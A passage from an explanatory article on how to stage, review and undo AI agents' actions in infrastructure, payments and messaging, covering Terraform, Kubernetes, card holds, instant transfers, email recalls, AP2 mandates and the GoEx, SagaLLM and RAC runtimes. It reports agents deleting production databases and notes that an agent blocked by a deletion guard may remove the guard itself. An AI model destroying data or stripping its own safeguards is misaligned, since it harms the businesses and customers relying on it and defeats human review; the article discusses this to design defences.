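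Terraform therefore can't ensure that a person has reviewed anything. The shop has to do that with credentials. It could give the agent a read-only credential for the infrastructure, which is usually enough to make a plan, and leave the changes to a separate service with its own credential, as in Salas's design. That service would apply only the exact files a reviewer had approved.

Planning has its own risks. A configuration can make Terraform run another program while it creates the plan, so an agent that writes the configuration can cause effects before anyone has reviewed it. This is another reason to keep powerful credentials away from the planning step. The saved plan file can also contain passwords in plain text, even where Terraform hides them on screen.

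### An edit that replaces a database

Suppose the shop asks its agent to make two changes: the billing service should retry a failed charge once instead of three times, and the orders database should be encrypted. The agent edits two lines of the configuration. A simplified, made-up plan might look like this:

```
  ~  billing-service    retries:   3 -> 1
-/+  orders-database    encrypted: false -> true   (forces replacement)

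Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The "~" marks a change to an existing object. The "-/+" means Terraform will destroy the object and then create a replacement. In this example, the hosting company can't encrypt an existing database, so Terraform has to create a new, encrypted one. The settings that force a replacement vary by hosting company and type of object.

The new database will have the right name and the right encryption setting, but no orders in it. Terraform manages the database as an object and doesn't copy its contents. The correct procedure would be to create a second, encrypted database, copy the orders into it, switch the billing service over, and delete the old one some time later.

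Someone who reviewed only the pull request would see "false" become "true" on one line, which looks like a security improvement. Only the plan shows that the change would delete the database, so the reviewer needs to see both. The "-/+" is easy to spot in a plan with two entries but not in one with 60, so a program should check every plan for database deletions and require separate approval for each.

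Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy an object marked "prevent_destroy". But this setting is in the same configuration that the agent edits, so an agent trying to get past the error may delete the setting. Some hosting companies offer deletion protection on their own systems, which is stronger if the credential that applies the plan can't switch it off.

Publishing on Replit carries a similar risk. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm that the change is a rename when Replit asks, Replit drops the old column along with its data.

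### Approvals that go stale

A plan describes the infrastructure as it was when Terraform made the plan, so applying it can fail if the infrastructure has since changed. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the user saves a plan to put a file into a bucket, a kind of online folder, but deletes the bucket by other means before applying the plan. Terraform then tries to upload the file and fails because the bucket is gone. The user has to make a new plan, which creates the bucket first.

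The longer a plan waits, the more likely this becomes. If relevant changes happen at random, once a day on average, the chance that at least one has happened after $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-t/24}.$$

This is about 4% after one hour and 63% after a day. If several agents working on the same infrastructure together make 10 such changes a day, it is 34% after one hour.

One solution is to block changes during the review. When a user runs the apply command without a saved plan, Terraform locks its record first and keeps the lock while it waits for an answer. Other Terraform runs then have to wait, which is the same drawback as when a database holds its locks for a human reviewer. The lock also doesn't stop anyone from changing the infrastructure through the hosting company's website. A saved plan avoids the long lock, but it can go stale.

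Terraform rejects a saved plan if another run has changed Terraform's record since the plan was made, but this check can't detect changes made outside Terraform. HashiCorp therefore advises teams that preview a change before code review to check the final plan again before they apply it. An automated version would make a new plan just before the deadline for applying the approved one, compare the two, and return the change to the reviewer if they differ.

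A fresh plan doesn't always show that the reason for an approval no longer holds. Suppose that on Friday the engineer approves replacing the orders database because it is new and empty. Over the weekend, the shop moves its live orders into it. A fresh plan on Monday is identical to the old one, because the database's settings haven't changed and Terraform doesn't check its contents.

The engineer could guard against this by attaching a condition to the approval, such as "only if the database contains no orders", and having a program check it immediately before the deletion. Salas's service makes a similar check. Such a condition protects only against changes that the reviewer thought of, so approvals of destructive plans should also expire quickly, perhaps within an hour.

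### When a change stops halfway

Terraform applies a plan by sending the hosting company a series of requests, up to 10 at a time by default, and each takes effect separately rather than as part of a single transaction. According to HashiCorp, if a request fails, Terraform reports the error, records the changes it has made, releases its lock and exits. It doesn't undo the changes that succeeded, and the infrastructure may be left in an invalid state.

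In the shop's plan, Terraform might destroy the old orders database and then fail to create the new one because the shop has reached its account's limit on databases, which would leave the shop with no orders database. Terraform has a setting to create the replacement before destroying the original, so that the old database survives if the creation fails. But the setting doesn't protect against a bad plan, because if the creation succeeds, Terraform still destroys the original and all the orders in it.

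The usual remedy is to fix the cause and apply the configuration again. Terraform then makes a new plan with only what is still missing. This works well for the account limit but doesn't help if the change itself was a mistake. HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* states that Terraform has no built-in rollback, so the user has to revert the configuration or recover an earlier state.

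"Recovering an earlier state" restores an old copy of Terraform's record of the infrastructure, but leaves the infrastructure itself unchanged. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Apply previous state file or undo plan*, thenom asked whether Terraform could undo the changes that had succeeded. A reply explained that rollback isn't well defined for infrastructure objects, because applying a plan often destroys things. If Terraform has replaced a database, reverting the configuration makes it destroy the second database and create a third, which is also empty.

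A saga has a compensation for each completed step, but an infrastructure change has one only if someone writes it in advance. The consultant Avinash Rajeev recommends in IT Brew that agents leave critical changes to fixed scripts, which can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation. For the orders database, the undo file would need to be a full copy of the data, made after the last order and before the deletion.

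### Dry runs and gradual rollouts

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Users submit a description of what they want to run, Kubernetes stores it, and programs called controllers then start and stop copies until what is running matches the description. With a server-side dry run, a user submits a change and Kubernetes processes it as if it were real, but doesn't store it. It fills in default values, applies the cluster's rules, and returns either an error or the description it would have stored. A client-side dry run happens mainly on the user's machine, so it skips many of the server's rules.

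Kubernetes can call outside programs before it accepts a change. If such a program creates a record each time it is called, for example, a dry run that calls it would have a real effect. Kubernetes therefore rejects a dry run that would call one of these programs unless the program's configuration declares that it has no side effects during dry runs. Kubernetes can't verify the declaration, but if it is missing, the dry run fails instead of causing an unnoticed effect.

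A successful dry run shows that Kubernetes would accept the change, but the change could still fail. Kubernetes doesn't store the description during a dry run, so the controllers never act on it. The dry run therefore can't reveal whether the new billing program would crash as soon as it starts.

Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change, so an agent that can preview the deletion of a volume can also delete it by leaving out the dry-run option. The shop would do better to have a separate service run the preview and return the result, so that the agent never holds the permission. This is easier with Terraform, because making a plan mostly needs read access.

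Gradual rollout deals with faults that a preview can't find. When a user changes a program, Kubernetes by default replaces the running copies in stages. If the shop runs eight copies of its billing program, at least six stay available throughout, and Kubernetes waits for new copies to report that they are ready before it removes more old ones. If they never do, the rollout stalls. After 10 minutes without progress, Kubernetes reports a failure, but somebody has to order a return to the old version or set up another tool to do it.

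In Kubernetes, "ready" usually means only that a program can receive requests. A billing program that charges everyone twice can still be ready, and Kubernetes will roll it out to all eight copies within minutes. To catch the fault, the shop would have to pause the rollout after updating one copy and compare its charges with those of the other seven.

Gradual rollout is little use for deleting a database, because nobody can delete part of it and check for customer complaints before deleting the rest. But a team can make the database unavailable first and destroy it later.

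### Waiting before deletion

Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, adds a waiting period between a request to delete something and its permanent destruction. Railway now waits 48 hours before it destroys a volume. When a user removes a production database on Replit, the database stops working at once, but Replit's support staff can recover it for seven days. Amazon's key management service waits at least seven days before it deletes an encryption key, and the customer can't shorten that minimum. The key is unusable in the meantime, so a program that still needs it fails while there is still time to cancel the deletion.

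The delay has to cover every way of requesting a deletion. Railway's website had the 48-hour window well before PocketOS lost its volume, but the API didn't. The delay also has to cover the backups. Railway has since started to delay deleting backups too, so a user who cancels in time gets them back with the volume.

Somebody has to learn about the deletion before the restore window closes. When a user deletes a volume on Railway's website, Railway emails them a link to restore it, which works if someone reads that inbox. PocketOS wouldn't have needed the email, because its software stopped working and Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes. But staff might not notice for weeks that an archive they open once a month is gone. PocketOS's volume disappeared on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopened. Seven days seems a safer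 minimum for anything a business can't recreate.

Delayed deletion usually protects against the removal of a whole database or volume, but not the deletion of data inside it. Replit's documentation distinguishes between recovering a removed database and restoring deleted rows or tables, and Lemkin's case called for restoring deleted data. An agent that can't delete a database can still empty it, and protecting against that requires a history of changes, like the one Neon kept. Users also need to check what their rollback includes. Replit's rollback now leaves databases unchanged by default. Users can choose to include the development database, but the production database needs a separate restore to an earlier point in time.

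## Payments and messages: holds, delays, refunds and corrections

Card networks have offered a form of staging for decades. When a hotel takes a card at booking, the guest's bank sets the money aside and the hotel collects it later. An agent that sells rooms or takes orders can use the same mechanism, because banks, card networks and payment processors already support it. Email offers a much weaker equivalent, and instant bank transfers offer almost none.

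### A $300 hold

A card payment can involve five operations. Authorization stages the payment by reserving an amount on the card, and capture promotes it by collecting some or all of that amount. A void discards the payment by cancelling the authorization before capture, while a refund compensates for it by sending money back after capture. A chargeback is also a compensation, but the cardholder starts it by contesting the payment through her own bank, and the merchant may object.

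Suppose a guest has $1,000 in her account and books two nights for $240. The hotel expects her to spend another $60 on meals, so it authorizes $300. Visa's *Authorization and Reversal Processing Requirements for Merchants* (2023) allows estimates like this if they are genuine and include no buffer for damage. She eats elsewhere, so the hotel captures $240 at checkout.

| | Guest's balance | Guest can spend | Hotel has gained |
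|---|---|---|---|
| Before booking | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| After the $300 hold | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |
| If the hotel voids the hold | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| If it captures $240 instead | $760 | $760 | $232.74 |
| If it later refunds the $240 | $1,000 | $1,000 | –$7.26 |

The $7.26 is the processing fee, which Stripe, a large payment processor, keeps when a merchant refunds the payment. Stripe's *Pricing built for any business model* lists card fees starting at 2.9% plus 30 cents. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says cancelling before capture costs nothing. Visa's guide lists a fee of 0.02% for each estimated authorization, which is six cents on $300, though a processor may not pass this on.

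After a refund, the guest sees the credit about 5 to 10 business days later, and her statement shows both the charge and the refund. If the merchant issues the refund very soon after the charge, it may go through as a reversal instead. The charge then disappears from her statement, and Stripe withholds no fee. The merchant finds out which happened by looking it up afterwards.

A void frees the money only after the guest's bank matches it to the original hold. When the hotel captured $240, it also had to release the unused $60, which Stripe does automatically and Visa requires within 24 hours. If the identifiers in the messages don't match, the bank may keep the whole $300 hold on top of the charge. The guest would then have $460 to spend instead of $760, and would probably think the hotel had charged her twice.

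### What a hold can do that an outbox can't

A payment request in the shop's own outbox affects no one, but the agent can't learn from it whether the payment will work. With an authorization, the agent gets a real answer from the bank and can go on to reserve the room without relying on a made-up acknowledgement. This has a small external effect, because the guest can't spend the $300 in the meantime and another purchase might fail.

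Holds also expire. According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, most online card holds last up to seven days, after which the bank releases the money and Stripe marks the payment as cancelled. Stripe's *Place an extended hold on an online card payment* says hotels can hold money for up to 30 days on the major networks, less six hours for Visa. If a merchant completes a payment too late, the cardholder can dispute it, according to TD's *Changes to Visa Rules on Maximum Allowed Time Frames*.

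If a reviewer forgets about a held payment, the hold expires, the guest isn't charged and the hotel loses its guarantee. Stripe is testing a feature that instead captures the payment automatically about six hours before the hold expires. This is useful for a merchant that has shipped the goods and forgotten to collect payment. But a merchant that uses the hold to give someone time to check an agent's work should leave the feature off, because it would treat a missed review as an approval.

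Merchants should also check that agents' orders go through the hold. WooCommerce, a program for running online shops, has a setting to capture payments later. WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide* explains that this setting does not apply to purchases made through AI agents unless the merchant has also enabled manual capture in its Stripe account. A shop that changed only the first setting would hold payments from people but collect those from agents immediately, so complete mediation would fail for the orders that most need the hold.

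Some payment methods, such as the Dutch system iDEAL and direct debits from US bank accounts, don't support holds through Stripe. With Afterpay, which splits a purchase into instalments, the merchant's software shows what looks like a hold, but the customer pays the first instalment at authorization and gets it refunded if the merchant never captures the payment.

### Refunds and chargebacks

Stripe's refund rules limit some of the mistakes the shop's support agent could make. A refund can only go to the original payment method, and the total refunded can't exceed the original charge. The agent therefore can't send the $120 to a stranger's bank account, although it can refund the wrong customer's order. A second full refund on the same charge would also fail. But this customer was charged twice, so if the agent issued the second refund on her other charge, it would go through and she would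 have the goods for free.

Stripe lets merchants cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand on its website. A runtime that issues a mistaken refund through Stripe's API therefore can't use the API to cancel it.

A refund can also fail after the request succeeds. If the customer's bank can't process it, the money returns to the shop's Stripe balance, which can take up to 30 days, and the shop has to refund her another way.

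Chargebacks give the payer a remedy that doesn't depend on the merchant's goodwill. Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* puts the limit for Visa cardholders at 120 days from the transaction or the expected delivery date. For services that a bankrupt merchant never provided, Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* described a limit in 2021 of 120 days after the last expected date of service, and at most 540 days after the payment. If the service was due $d$ days after the payment, the last day for a dispute was day

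$$\min(d + 120,\ 540).$$

A guest who paid 300 days before her stay could contest the charge up to 420 days after paying, so a merchant's agent can't treat a captured payment as final when checkout ends.

A merchant pays for a chargeback even when it wins the dispute. Stripe's *Pricing built for businesses of all sizes* lists a Canadian fee of CA$15 for each dispute received and another CA$15 for responding. Stripe returns only the second fee if the merchant wins.

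If a customer complains to both the shop and her bank, the shop might refund her while the bank is still handling the dispute. Stripe warns that with bank debits she may then receive the money twice. For cards, it recommends accepting or challenging the dispute instead of issuing a refund. An agent that handles complaints should check for an open dispute before it refunds anything.

### Transfers that are final on arrival

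FedNow is an instant payment service that the US Federal Reserve runs at all hours, every day. Under Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), a payment goes through these steps:

1. The payer's bank sends a payment order to FedNow.
2. FedNow asks the receiving bank whether it intends to accept the payment. The receiving bank should check, among other things, that it has an account for the named recipient.
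3. If the bank agrees, FedNow moves the money between the two banks' accounts, and from then on the settlement is final.
4. The receiving bank makes the money available to the recipient immediately.

The second step resembles a vote in two-phase commit, but it takes seconds, and the receiving bank cannot tell whether the payer's agent chose the right recipient or amount.

The receiving bank can also take the money without crediting the recipient's account while it investigates, if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient isn't entitled or permitted to receive the payment. The bank decides whether to hold a payment this way, and the payer can't request it in advance.

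Suppose the shop's agent refunds the $120 by instant transfer on a Friday afternoon and sends it to the wrong account. The recipient can spend the money immediately. The Federal Reserve has no obligation to cancel the payment. If it accepts a cancellation request from the shop's bank, its only duty is to forward the request to the receiving bank. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), the shop's bank should make the request within 60 days, unless it is reporting fraud, and the receiving bank should respond by midnight on the next business day, which is Monday. The receiving bank can agree to return all or part of the money, refuse, or take up to 10 business days to investigate. Any money it returns is sent as a new payment.

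The Paypers' *US Faster Payments Council issues instant payments fraud guidance* notes that card-style chargebacks and reversals largely don't apply to instant payments. A $120 refund is therefore reversible at a cost if it goes through a card system, but close to irreversible if it is sent as an instant payment. A runtime with a single class for "refund" doesn't distinguish these cases, and an agent that can choose the payment system also chooses whether anyone can correct its mistakes.

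Instant transfers can still be a good choice. Suppose one payment in 100 goes wrong, and banks recover half the money from wrong transfers. For $240 payments, the average loss is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 240 = \$1.20$ per transfer, while the card fee is $7.26 on every payment. If instant transfers cost a company a few cents each, it could hold each one in its own outbox, pay someone to check the recipient, and still spend less than it would on card fees. The average is less reassuring for a company that makes one $200,000 payment a month, because a single mistake could lose the full amount.

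### Signed mandates

A hotel's hold on a card doesn't protect a guest whose own agent books the room, because the hotel decides when to collect the held money. The guest has to decide whether to buy before the agent can hand over her card details. Most online payment systems assume that a person makes this decision by clicking "buy". AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google introduced in 2025, tries to replace the click with proof that the user authorized an agent to make a particular purchase.

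The proof is a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user allows. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes AP2's first version, which had an "intent mandate" for the user's instructions and a "cart mandate" for the exact items and price. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* now distinguishes open mandates, which set limits, from closed mandates, which approve one purchase. Each kind has one mandate for the checkout (what the user is buying) and one for the payment.

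Suppose the guest tells her agent to book a hotel for two nights in May for at most $300, and then goes to work.

1. The agent drafts open mandates with these limits. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model in it, shows them to the guest, and she approves them there. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
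2. The agent finds a room for $240. The hotel sends it a signed description of the checkout.
3. The agent signs closed mandates tied to that exact checkout by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the description.
4. The company that holds the guest's card details checks the payment mandates against her limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The hotel checks the checkout mandates in the same way and takes the payment through its processor. Both sides of the purchase produce signed receipts.

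If the guest is present, she sees and approves the finished checkout herself, so nobody needs the open mandates. AP2 calls this the "direct" mode, in which a person makes both the general and the particular decision. In the "autonomous" mode, the agent signs the particular purchase, and ordinary programs at the hotel and the card company check whether it fits within the limits.

These checks have to run in ordinary, predictable code because the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. This is a sound choice, but code can only check the limits that somebody wrote down. A non-refundable room at $240 and a refundable one at $250 both satisfy a $300 limit, though most people with uncertain plans would prefer the refundable one. A user who wants to be able to cancel for a refund has to include that in the limits, in a form the hotel's software can evaluate.

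An agent could also reuse one open mandate for $300 to try to book rooms at three hotels, with each booking within the limit. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Because this rule depends on the agent, which AP2 treats as untrusted, the company that releases the payment credentials would do well to keep its own count of each mandate's uses.

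AP2 doesn't reverse anything. If the guest contests the charge, the mandates and receipts can show what she approved and what the hotel was told, but the specification leaves others to decide how to use them in a dispute. The evidence could work against her, since an open mandate with loose limits shows that she authorized a purchase she never saw.

### Agent payment schemes in late 2026

In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard contributed a related framework, Verifiable Intent, which keeps a shared record of the actions a user approved. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop both into standards. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2, which added the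 autonomous mode, still has a pre-release number.

AP2 also has competitors. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, September 2026) reports on an effort to make the schemes work together. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, October 2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. A shop that builds its approval process around one scheme's mandates may have to rebuild it. It seems safer for the shop to keep its own record of who approved what and translate that into whichever format a payment needs.

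### Drafts and delayed sending

A draft is the simplest staged message. The agent writes the email and saves it, and a person reads it and presses "send". The agent's credential determines whether it could send the email without that person. Microsoft has separate permissions for writing drafts and for sending mail. Gmail's permission for managing drafts also allows a program to send them, so an organization that uses Gmail should keep the credential in a separate service and give the agent only a tool that saves drafts.

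With delayed sending, by contrast, the message goes out unless someone stops it. Gmail's "Undo Send", a familiar example, holds each message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, as the user has chosen, and shows an "Undo" button. Pressing the button returns the message to the drafts. When the delay ends, the button disappears and Gmail sends the message, which the feature cannot then retract.

A thirty-second delay is enough for a person who notices a missing attachment as she clicks, but rarely for an agent's mistakes, which tend to surface later in the task. Suppose the support agent emails the customer that her refund is complete, and two minutes later the payment provider rejects the refund. Holding the email until the end of the task would have kept the false message from going out. The delay also has to apply to the route the agent uses. Gmail's own apps have an "Undo" button, but a program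 that sends through Gmail's API doesn't get one.

A card refund can fail weeks after the request, so no reasonable delay in notifying the customer will catch every failure. It helps more to word the message so that it stays true even if the bank sends the money back, for example "We have requested a refund of $120, which usually takes 5 to 10 business days" instead of "We have refunded $120."

### Recalls and corrections

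Recall features try to remove a message after delivery. Outlook can do this when the sender and recipient belong to the same organisation, because one company then controls both mailboxes. The older version failed if the recipient had opened the message. The newer one can remove read messages too, if the organisation's settings allow it. Neither version can remove a message from a customer's mailbox at another provider. Chat services that run both ends of a conversation can delete a message from everyone's screen, often leaving a deletion notice.

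Outside these closed systems, the sender can only send another message. Suppose the customer reads that the shop has refunded $210, when the correct amount is $120. An hour later she reads a correction. If $K$ is everything she knew before, the first message $m_1$ and the correction $m_2$ leave her with

$$K \cup \{m_1, m_2\}.$$

Rolling back an email that stated the wrong amount would mean returning the recipient to what she knew before she read it. A second email can't do that, because it can only add to what she has read. The correction is a compensation, and it works if she now believes the right amount and hasn't yet acted on the wrong one.

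Correcting a message may not be enough if the recipient has already acted on it, and the sender may have to pay compensation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger bought tickets after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Although the correct rule was on another page of the airline's website, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages.

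If the first email disclosed another customer's address, a correction may make things worse by drawing attention to it. The shop can ask the recipient to delete the email but can't check whether she did.

### Defining residue

Residue is the difference that remains, after compensation, between the world as it is and the world as it would have been if the action had never happened. Comparing with the world before the action would also count changes that the action didn't cause. If the guest bought lunch while waiting for her refund, her balance is lower, but not because of the hotel.

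By that measure, the residue of the refunded hotel charge is the $7.26 the hotel lost, the days the guest spent without her $240, two lines on a statement, and perhaps an email about the refund. These effects fall on different people, and whoever set up the agent may notice only the $7.26. If the guest missed a rent payment because she was short of money, that is also part of the residue, although neither the hotel nor Stripe would have a record of it.

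The definition also shows why a void leaves little to correct but isn't a perfect rollback. The balances are the same as if the hotel had never placed the hold, but the guest couldn't spend $300 of her own money for a few days.

### Who can refuse a correction

An agent's runtime can always discard what is still in its own outbox. After release, most corrections need somebody else's cooperation.

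| Correction | Who can prevent it | Residue even if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Voiding a hold | The merchant, by capturing first | Money the payer couldn't use |
| Refunding a card payment | Stripe's financial partners or the customer's bank | Fees, and days of waiting |
| Returning an instant transfer | The receiving bank | Time without the money |
| Recalling an email within an organisation | The organisation, through its settings | Whatever the recipient read |
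| Sending a correction | The recipient's mail filter, or a recipient who doesn't read it | The first message |

A tool named "undo_payment" would therefore be misleading, since it can only request the money's return. The agent may treat a successful call as proof that the money is back and tell the customer so. It would be better for the tool to report the request's actual status. FedNow's possible responses (accepted, partly accepted, refused and under investigation) are a good model, and Stripe reports whether a refund is pending, has succeeded or has failed.

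The runtime also needs to keep the task open until the institution reports the final result, which could take a month for the $120 card refund. If the runtime closed the task as soon as Stripe accepted the request, the refund could fail three weeks later with nobody assigned to notice, and the customer would still have an email promising her the money.

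## Acting first and undoing afterwards: GoEx, SagaLLM and RAC

An agent that books a trip can't leave the flight in an outbox, because it needs confirmed dates before it can choose a hotel. Some runtimes therefore let such actions take effect at once and try to undo them if something goes wrong later. GoEx, from researchers at Berkeley, proposed this for language-model agents in April 2024. SagaLLM followed in 2025 and RAC in May 2026. Both borrow the database saga, in which each completed step has a compensating action meant to undo it.

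GoEx is based on the view that people can judge a result more easily than a proposal. A shop owner who can't read a database command can open the customer list afterwards and see that half the names are missing. Patil and colleagues compare this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably a better test than checking the recipe. They accept that an audit report is different, because its reader may want to check how the auditor reached the conclusions.

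A stronger objection, from their own list of problems with agents, is that feedback on an agent's action often arrives late, and by then other work may depend on the result. If the agent removes the names on Monday and the owner looks at the list on Friday, four days of mailings have gone to the wrong people. A mistake also has to be visible in the result before anyone can undo it, and one wrong refund among 500 correct ones looks like the others.

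### How GoEx finds an undo action

For an action on an outside service, GoEx first looks in a table that pairs known actions with their undo actions. If the table has no match, the language model writes an undo action, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues say this allows the model to be "wrong at most once". Even one failed undo is unacceptable if the action closed a customer's account. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

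A tool's name may not be enough to determine how to undo its action. The natural way to undo sending a Slack message is to delete it, but a deletion tool may require the number of messages to delete, and too high a number would remove other messages too.

When an action can't be undone, GoEx limits the agent's credentials. It keeps the user's keys on her own device and gives each run only the keys it seems to need, which it determines by searching her request for the names of services. A request to send a Slack message releases the Slack key but not the bank key, so the agent can't make an accidental transfer, but it can still message the wrong colleague. The search is crude, since "tell Anna on Slack that the bank called" could release both keys. Developers can replace it with a better rule.

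### A generated reversal or an open transaction

GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change, and the user chooses between them. In the first, the model uses the original command and the database's schema (its tables and columns) to write a command for reversing the change. The change commits immediately, so other people can keep working. In the second, GoEx runs the command inside a transaction and leaves the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back.

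Suppose the shop asks its agent to move every customer on the "trial" plan to the "basic" plan, then changes its mind. The obvious reversal moves everyone on "basic" to "trial":

| Customer | Before | After the change | After the generated reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Trial | Basic | Trial |
| Ben | Basic | Basic | Trial |

Ben was on the basic plan all along, and the reversal has moved him to a plan he never had. The model couldn't have predicted this from the command and the schema, because neither shows who was on which plan.

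GoEx tests each reversal before relying on it, but the test runs on a small stand-in database that the model also writes. If the stand-in contains only trial customers, the test passes. A single misunderstanding by the model can therefore lead to errors in the command, the reversal and the test.

Rolling back the open transaction would put Ana and Ben back on the right plans, but the database may hold its locks while the user decides. A third option is to save the affected rows before the change. The reversal could then use the real old values, though it would still have to avoid overwriting anything other people had edited since.

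Patil and colleagues describe a design and release the code, but they don't report how often the model writes a correct reversal. Such figures are rare. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works for their survey of agents that keep state between sessions and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it used. The 27 include systems that restore an agent's own memory and systems that compensate for a half-finished workflow, so the number that undo outside effects is smaller still. The survey doesn't cover every relevant work, but many of its searches were specifically for rollback and related controls, so the low count probably isn't due to a lack of looking.

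### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga to groups of agents that share a task. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. The model proposes itineraries, the user picks one, and the system turns it into five bookings, each paired with a cancellation. If a booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the earlier ones in reverse order. The model then revises the plan, and the user approves the new version before the system books anything else.

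SagaLLM also keeps a record, outside the model's memory, of what each step did, why, and which other steps depend on it. Separate agents with short contexts check the work, because models are poor at finding their own mistakes.

One of Chang and Geng's tests shows why the record matters. In a wedding-planning problem, news of a traffic accident arrives at 1 p.m., and the model has to revise its schedule. DeepSeek R1 produced a plan in which a driver sets off for the airport just after one, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that makes this kind of error about past events could also miss a booking that it needs to cancel.

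The tests provide little evidence of how well SagaLLM undoes real actions. Chang and Geng ran four scheduling problems in March 2025 and presented the results as worked timetables, without success rates. None of the problems required getting a refund from an airline, and "compensation" largely meant revising a timetable. For example, if a driver is 10 minutes into a 40-minute journey when traffic triples the remaining time, the whole journey takes $10 + 3 \times 30 = 100$ minutes.

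### How RAC recovers

RAC gives most of the recovery work to ordinary software. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe it as an addition to existing agent frameworks such as LangGraph, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. It works like this:

1. Before each tool call, RAC writes the tool and its inputs to a durable log and marks the call as pending.
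2. If the call succeeds, RAC logs the result and marks the call as completed.
3. If the call fails, RAC uses the error code and a language model to judge whether the problem is temporary. If it is, RAC tries again, pausing between attempts.
4. If the call still fails, RAC asks the model for another tool that could do the same job, and tries that.
5. If no alternative works, RAC uses the log to work out which calls depended on which, and compensates for them in reverse order.
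6. RAC adds a report of all this to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

Suppose an agent has to change a customer's flight and hotel, then charge her a change fee. The flight change succeeds, but the hotel has no rooms on the new dates and RAC finds no alternative, so RAC changes the flight back. The agent reads RAC's report and doesn't charge the fee. The agent doesn't have to work out the recovery itself. Perera and colleagues say models do this unreliably once a conversation is full of errors and retries.

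RAC always compensates for the whole run, so the traveller who would have kept her flight and hotel and taken the train would lose both bookings. Perera and colleagues argue that a partial rollback would rarely help, because RAC has already tried retries and alternatives by then. But those alternatives only replace one tool with another, and the traveller's best option was to change the plan.

In the published algorithm, RAC stops the rollback at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user. If the hotel refused to cancel, RAC would stop before trying to cancel the flight, even though the airline might have accepted the cancellation. It would be better to attempt any remaining compensations that don't depend on the failed one.

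### Where the compensations come from

RAC can identify which tool undoes another from the developer's settings, from the tool's own description or, as a last resort, from a language model. Perera and colleagues rank the developer's settings first in one part of the paper and the tool's description first in another, so anyone who supplies both should check which one RAC uses.

The tool descriptions use Model Context Protocol, whose standard hints don't cover how to reverse an action. RAC adds an annotation that names the compensating tool, so a flight-booking tool can point to "cancel_flight" on the same server. The tool's publisher writes the annotation once, and every agent that uses the tool can use it. RAC also needs the inputs for the cancellation, such as the confirmation number that the booking returned. If nobody has specified where to find them, the model works it out from the earlier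 calls.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this rule with the example of a print command. There is no "unprint", they argue, and raising an error for every print would disrupt normal work. The rule is reasonable for text on a programmer's screen, but it also applies to a tool that sends email. Many tools have no compensation because nobody can reverse what they do, so the rule is least reliable where a mistake would do the most lasting harm.

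Suppose the shop's support agent marks an order as refunded, emails the customer that her money is on its way, and then finds that the refund has permanently failed. RAC restores the order record but skips the email, treating it like a lookup that leaves nothing to undo. The customer still expects the money, but the agent reads that the rollback has finished and has little reason to email her again.

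The solution is to distinguish tools that have no effect from tools that have no known compensation. Before the run starts, RAC could accept tools that a trusted developer has marked as read-only, use the known compensations for others, and refer the rest to the developer. The developer would have to mark the print command as harmless only once, and would put the email tool behind an outbox or an approval. Perera and colleagues mention letting the user decide through a setting, or having a model judge whether a tool has side effects, but leave both for future work.

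### What the evaluation measured

Perera and colleagues claim that, on complex problems, RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in both time and tokens than recovery methods that rely on a language model. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and they largely determine its cost.) They compared RAC with a plain LangGraph agent, the same agent with recovery instructions and examples in its prompt, and SagaLLM. In the main tests, they ran each problem three times using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

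SagaLLM's published code failed when the RAC team ran it, and SagaLLM's authors didn't reply to the team's questions. The RAC team repaired the code using the description in the SagaLLM paper and released the repaired version. The comparison therefore depends partly on how well the team understood a competing system.

The first benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service. An agent succeeds if it completes the task or hands it to a person without leaving side effects.

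| Area | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82%, 52 seconds, 48,000 tokens | 97%, 76 seconds, 80,000 tokens | 97%, 50 seconds, 77,000 tokens |
| Retail | 90%, 28 seconds, 49,000 tokens | 98%, 65 seconds, 71,000 tokens | 100%, 22 seconds, 66,000 tokens |
| Telecom | 45%, 16 seconds, 49,000 tokens | 100%, 32 seconds, 100,000 tokens | 99%, 58 seconds, 176,000 tokens |

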